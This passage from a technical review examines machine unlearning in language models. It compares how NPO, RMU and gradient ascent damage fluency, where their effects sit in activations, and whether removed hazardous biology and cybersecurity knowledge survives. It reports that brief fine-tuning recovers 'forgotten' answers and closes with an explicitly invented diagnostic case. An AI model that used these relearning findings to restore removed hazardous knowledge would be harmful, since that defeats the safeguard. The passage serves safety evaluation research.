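| Yi-34B | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 98.9% |

High classifier accuracy does not prove that a model is damaged, because the classifier can rely on any consistent difference, such as shorter answers. After unlearning with NPO, Qwen lost 5.5 points of MMLU accuracy and Yi lost 31, yet the classifier recognized both from their MMLU answers almost every time.

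The classifier barely beat guessing on Zephyr after RMU when the prompts were unrelated to hazardous topics, and a version trained only on MMLU answers did no better (52.7%). RMU's effects on Zephyr hardly showed in the text of those answers.

Training the classifier on one kind of prompt and testing it on the other shows whether unlearning changed both kinds of answer in the same way. When trained only on hazardous answers, the classifier was at least 98% accurate on NPO models' MMLU answers, but only 52% to 61% accurate on RMU models'. NPO evidently changed both kinds of answer in similar ways, whereas RMU's garbling did not carry over to harmless topics.

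RMU also seems to have changed Yi's fluent answers, in a way that had little to do with the garbling. A classifier trained only on MMLU answers reached 98.9% on new MMLU answers and 68.7% on hazardous ones.

These tests probably understate how often RMU spoils harmless prompts, because few MMLU questions contain words that trigger it, such as "Challenger" in Peleg and colleagues' model. Even when RMU's damage is limited to a narrow subject, it can appear in any harmless prompt that contains a trigger word.

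The shape of the distribution on forget-set prompts does not predict how far the damage extends. After NPO, Zephyr, Llama and Yi all had peaked predictions on those prompts, but only Yi's predictions were flat on MMLU prompts. To judge how far the damage extends, a researcher has to repeat the measurements on unrelated prompts, including some that share words with the forget set.

### Ordinary words in unrelated text

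Unlearning can also make individual words less likely in unrelated contexts. If a developer wants a model to forget that John Doe is a carpenter, "carpenter" should become less likely after a question about his job, but not in an article about building houses. Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* to explain this side effect, which they found in NPO.

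One study used NPO to remove 10% of TOFU, then looked for tokens from the forget set in 100 passages of Wikipedia text. At each occurrence, it compared the token's probability under the unlearned model with its probability under a retain model. The unlearned model's probabilities were lower by 0.12 on average. Some tokens' probabilities fell from nearly 1 to 0, although the passages had nothing to do with TOFU's invented authors.

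The average is large because most words in the forget set are grammatical words that appear in almost any text. Since NPO pushes the logits in the same direction as gradient ascent, this supports half of the explanation suggested earlier for gradient ascent's loops, that words common in the forget set become less likely everywhere. The other half, that some rarer word becomes more likely everywhere, is untested because Scholten and colleagues do not report which tokens gained the lost probability.

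The paper's own method, Partial Model Collapse, never trains against the original answer. It samples several answers from the model, selects one, favoring those least like the original model's answer, and trains on it. In the Wikipedia test, the changes it made to probabilities were small and centered on zero. The paper concludes that training against specific answers can distort predictions elsewhere. However, NPO was the only such method in this comparison, and a gentler NPO run might distort them less.

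This kind of damage can occur without either signature. A word whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.7 is still the most likely choice, so greedy decoding produces the same text. A fluent model can therefore have widespread damage that is visible only in its probabilities.

### Where the damage sits

Chen and colleagues recorded activations in the original and unlearned versions of the models as each wrote 100-token answers to 3,000 MMLU questions. They then compared the two versions' positions along the first singular vector, the direction in which the activations varied most.

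After NPO, the final-layer activations shifted clearly in all four models. After RMU, the final-layer activations overlapped with those from before unlearning, and the differences appeared in the layers that RMU had edited. The shift was slight at layer 7 in Zephyr and clearer at layer 7 in Llama. There was also a shift at layer 10 in Qwen, and the strongest shifts were at layers 13 to 15 in Yi.

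The NPO measurements are consistent with the idea that NPO overwrites a model's output preferences while RMU scrambles a signal inside it, but they don't establish it. Each layer passes its results to the next, so a change anywhere in a model can alter the final activations. Chen and colleagues don't show earlier layers for NPO, so the shift could have begun well before the last one.

The models were also processing different text, because each one took in its own answer as it generated it. The NPO model might have been processing punctuation while the original was processing a paragraph about economics, so some of the shift probably comes from the difference in text rather than in the weights.

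For RMU, the location of the damage is partly known because Chen and colleagues trained only three layers in Zephyr, Llama, Qwen and Yi. The traces show that the edits remain visible on harmless topics, but not that they cause the garbling on hazardous ones. The informal experiment on the released Zephyr model is better evidence for a scrambled internal signal, because the model's answers became fluent when the experimenters removed the steering direction.

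RMU's effects also reach the final layer in a less obvious form. A classifier given final-layer activations identified RMU models with at least 98% accuracy on all three kinds of prompt, including Zephyr on MMLU, where the text gave almost no clue. Chen and colleagues also plot a clear separation between the original and unlearned models using UMAP, which compresses many dimensions into two. Their version of UMAP used the model labels to arrange the points, so some separation was built in. The classifier's accuracy on new questions is stronger evidence.

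It is less clear what that classifier detected. One trained on Zephyr's activations was 99.5% accurate on Qwen and 98.9% on Yi, while one trained on Llama's was close to guessing on the other three. The first result is surprising because the same position in two models' activation vectors normally has no shared meaning. The classifier may have relied on something coarse, such as the overall size of the activations or the length of the answers. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations differ, but not that the model's internal representation of any subject is damaged.

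A fairer comparison would give both versions the same text and examine every layer. If NPO mainly changed output preferences, the early and middle layers should look nearly normal. Researchers could then swap activations between the versions, one layer at a time, to see where the predictions change. Without such a test, the idea that NPO overwrites output preferences is only a reasonable guess. There is direct experimental evidence, in at least one model, that RMU scrambles the internal signal.

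### Whether the knowledge is gone

Multiple-choice tests show that a model can produce garbled text and still retain knowledge. The table gives the accuracies Chen and colleagues reported on the two hazardous subjects for the original, RMU and NPO models, in that order. Guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.7% → 30.6% → 24.8% | 44.4% → 27.8% → 37.1% |
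| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% → 38.8% → 26.9% | 43.9% → 25.1% → 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% → 29.7% → 39.4% | 53.0% → 26.7% → 45.9% |
| Yi-34B | 74.0% → 30.8% → 32.9% | 49.3% → 28.6% → 30.4% |

After NPO, Zephyr and Llama gave nearly all their probability to a single first token when asked a hazardous question without answer options. When given four options, both still answered 37% of cybersecurity questions correctly, only about seven points less than before unlearning. RMU flattened Llama's predictions, but the model still answered 38.8% of biology questions correctly. Both signatures can therefore appear in models that still score well above chance on the subjects they were trained to forget.

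Lu and colleagues found that models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO quickly regained the forgotten answers when fine-tuned on the forget set again. So did a model that had learned to reply "I don't know". A model unlearned with DareU, Lu and colleagues' own method, resisted relearning for longer, though not as well as one retrained without the forget set.

The retrained model is an essential control because this fine-tuning itself teaches the answers, so even a model that had never seen them would improve. Only improvement faster than the retrained model's suggests that some knowledge of the answers survived unlearning. The plotted gains are hard to compare, however, because Lu and colleagues set every model's starting score to zero. The gradient ascent model actually started with a ROUGE score of 0.000, and the retrained model started with 0.381. The gradient ascent model could therefore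 gain 0.381 just by reaching the level of a model that had never seen the answers, and much of that gain might come from writing proper sentences again. The NPO model started at 0.286, so catching up in this way explains less of its recovery.

Yin and colleagues reduce the problem by testing forgotten answers that were not part of the fine-tuning. After brief fine-tuning on a few other forgotten answers, the models substantially recovered the held-out ones under all fourteen unlearning methods in the main comparison, including GradDiff, NPO and RMU. The fine-tuning can't have taught the models many of these facts, but it could have restored the usual wording of a TOFU answer.

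Yin and colleagues report an average ROUGE of 0.41 after this fine-tuning. In other TOFU experiments, models that had never been trained on the forget set scored 0.38 and 0.42 on its questions without this fine-tuning. The base models differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but an overlap of about 0.4 is not enough by itself to show that a model has retained a fact. Fine-tuning a retain model the same way would show how much of the score comes from style and guesswork.

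Heavy suppression can leave a clue that the model retains the knowledge. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 forget-set questions into multiple-choice form and reworded the correct answers. When the NPO model assigned one option an extremely low probability, that option was frequently the correct one. A model that had never learned the facts would not be expected to single out the right answer this way. NPO had trained the model to avoid the answer, and the model can do that consistently only if it distinguishes the answer from the wrong ones.

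The garbling may also reveal which topic somebody tried to remove, which is a problem if the subject of the unlearning request was meant to stay private. Chen and colleagues used entropy and three other measures of the next-token distribution to tell prompts on the forgotten topics from other prompts with more than 70% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The most detailed comparison with retrained models comes from image classifiers. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) removed one class of images from a model and trained ten other models from scratch without that class. It compared activations just before the last layer using centered kernel alignment, which scores higher the more similarly two models arrange the same images. Another retrained model, kept out of the reference group, shows how similar independently trained models normally are. SCRUB is the method that left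 fragments in Lu and colleagues' language model, and the other three methods are for classifiers.

| Model | Accuracy on removed class | Accuracy on other classes | Similarity to retrained models on removed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.35% | 0.580 |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 98.74% | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 98.98% | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0.00% | 97.39% | 0.603 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 97.87% | 0.087 |
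| UNSIR | 0.00% | 27.55% | 0.017 |

SCRUB's forgetting was close to perfect as measured by accuracy, but its internal representation of the removed class was even less like a retrained model's than the original model's was. SSD's representation was only slightly closer to the retrained model's than the original's was. UNSIR removed the class but also ruined most of the rest, much like gradient ascent in language models.

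A mismatch of this kind is not automatically leftover knowledge. Suppose a classifier computes its outputs as $W h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the activation and $W$ is the last layer's weights. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$W h(x) = (W A^{-1})(A h(x)).$$

A model with activations $h(x)$ and last-layer weights $W$ gives exactly the same outputs as one with activations $A h(x)$ and last-layer weights $W A^{-1}$. Their representations may look different but contain the same information. The very low scores for Amnesiac and UNSIR could likewise come from new damage rather than remaining traces of the removed class.

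Yong and colleagues also found that the mismatches were associated with faster relearning of the removed class, which is more direct evidence that something useful had survived. Their experiments used image classifiers, which can't produce loops or gibberish, and did not include gradient ascent, NPO or RMU. The results show that output tests can miss a difference inside a model, but not which text signature would accompany that difference.

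Neither repetition loops nor high-entropy gibberish is evidence that a fact has been removed, because a model can produce either on one prompt and still state the fact on another. Garbled text does not prove that the fact survived either, since a badly damaged model may have lost it along with much else. Successful removal does not require either kind of nonsense, as the retain model's fluent answers show.

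### An invented case, from text to diagnosis

The following case and its numbers are invented. An engineer receives an unlearned model, its original version, and a retain model, which share a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Somebody tried to remove facts about Mirela Osk, a fictional novelist, but didn't record the method. When asked where Osk trained as a glassblower, the unlearned model outputs the word "river" sixty times under greedy decoding.

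The longest run is 60 tokens and the share of distinct tokens is $1/60 \approx 0.02$, so the text is a one-token loop. The engineer averages the entropy over the whole answer and gets 0.42 nats, or about 1.5 effective tokens. She diagnoses low-entropy collapse, suspects gradient ascent, and expects damage on every topic.

Her diagnosis is wrong, and plotting the predictions by position shows why.

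| Position in answer | Probability of "river" | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 7.2 | 1,340 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 6.8 | 900 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 5.1 | 160 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2.4 | 11 |
| 5 to 60 | 0.995 | 0.07 | 1.07 |

The last 56 positions dominate the average, and by then the loop has reinforced itself. At the first position, the unlearned model has about 1,340 effective tokens, compared with 3 for the original model. "River" has a probability of only 0.03 there, but greedy decoding picks it because no other token is more likely.

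She next samples twenty answers at a temperature of 1. The chance that a sample reproduces the full loop is

$$0.03 \times 0.12 \times 0.40 \times 0.75 \times 0.995^{56} \approx 0.0008,$$

or about 1 in 1,200. None of the twenty samples does. Nineteen contain unrelated tokens throughout, and one falls into a loop of a different word near the end. The underlying signature is high-entropy gibberish, which greedy decoding and self-reinforcement have turned into a loop.

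She asks 300 questions on other subjects to check how far the damage reaches. The answers are coherent, and their first-token entropy is close to the original model's. But a harmless question about a chemist also called Osk produces more gibberish, so the damage seems to depend on the name rather than the novelist.

She then asks both versions the same questions about Osk and compares their activations. The activations match through layer 4, begin to separate at layer 5, and differ sharply at layer 7, where the unlearned model's activations all point in nearly the same direction. On other subjects, the two versions' activations stay close at every layer. This pattern fits RMU. Training for maximum entropy could also flatten the predictions, but nothing about it would specifically make the activations line up. She treats RMU as only the likely method because she has not yet tested whether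 changing those activations changes the text.

Finally, she asks twenty questions that describe Osk's life and books without naming her. The unlearned model gets eleven right, and the retain model gets two. The engineer now thinks the name "Osk" triggers a disturbance in the middle layers that flattens the predictions but doesn't affect most other topics. Many of the facts about Osk are still in the weights.
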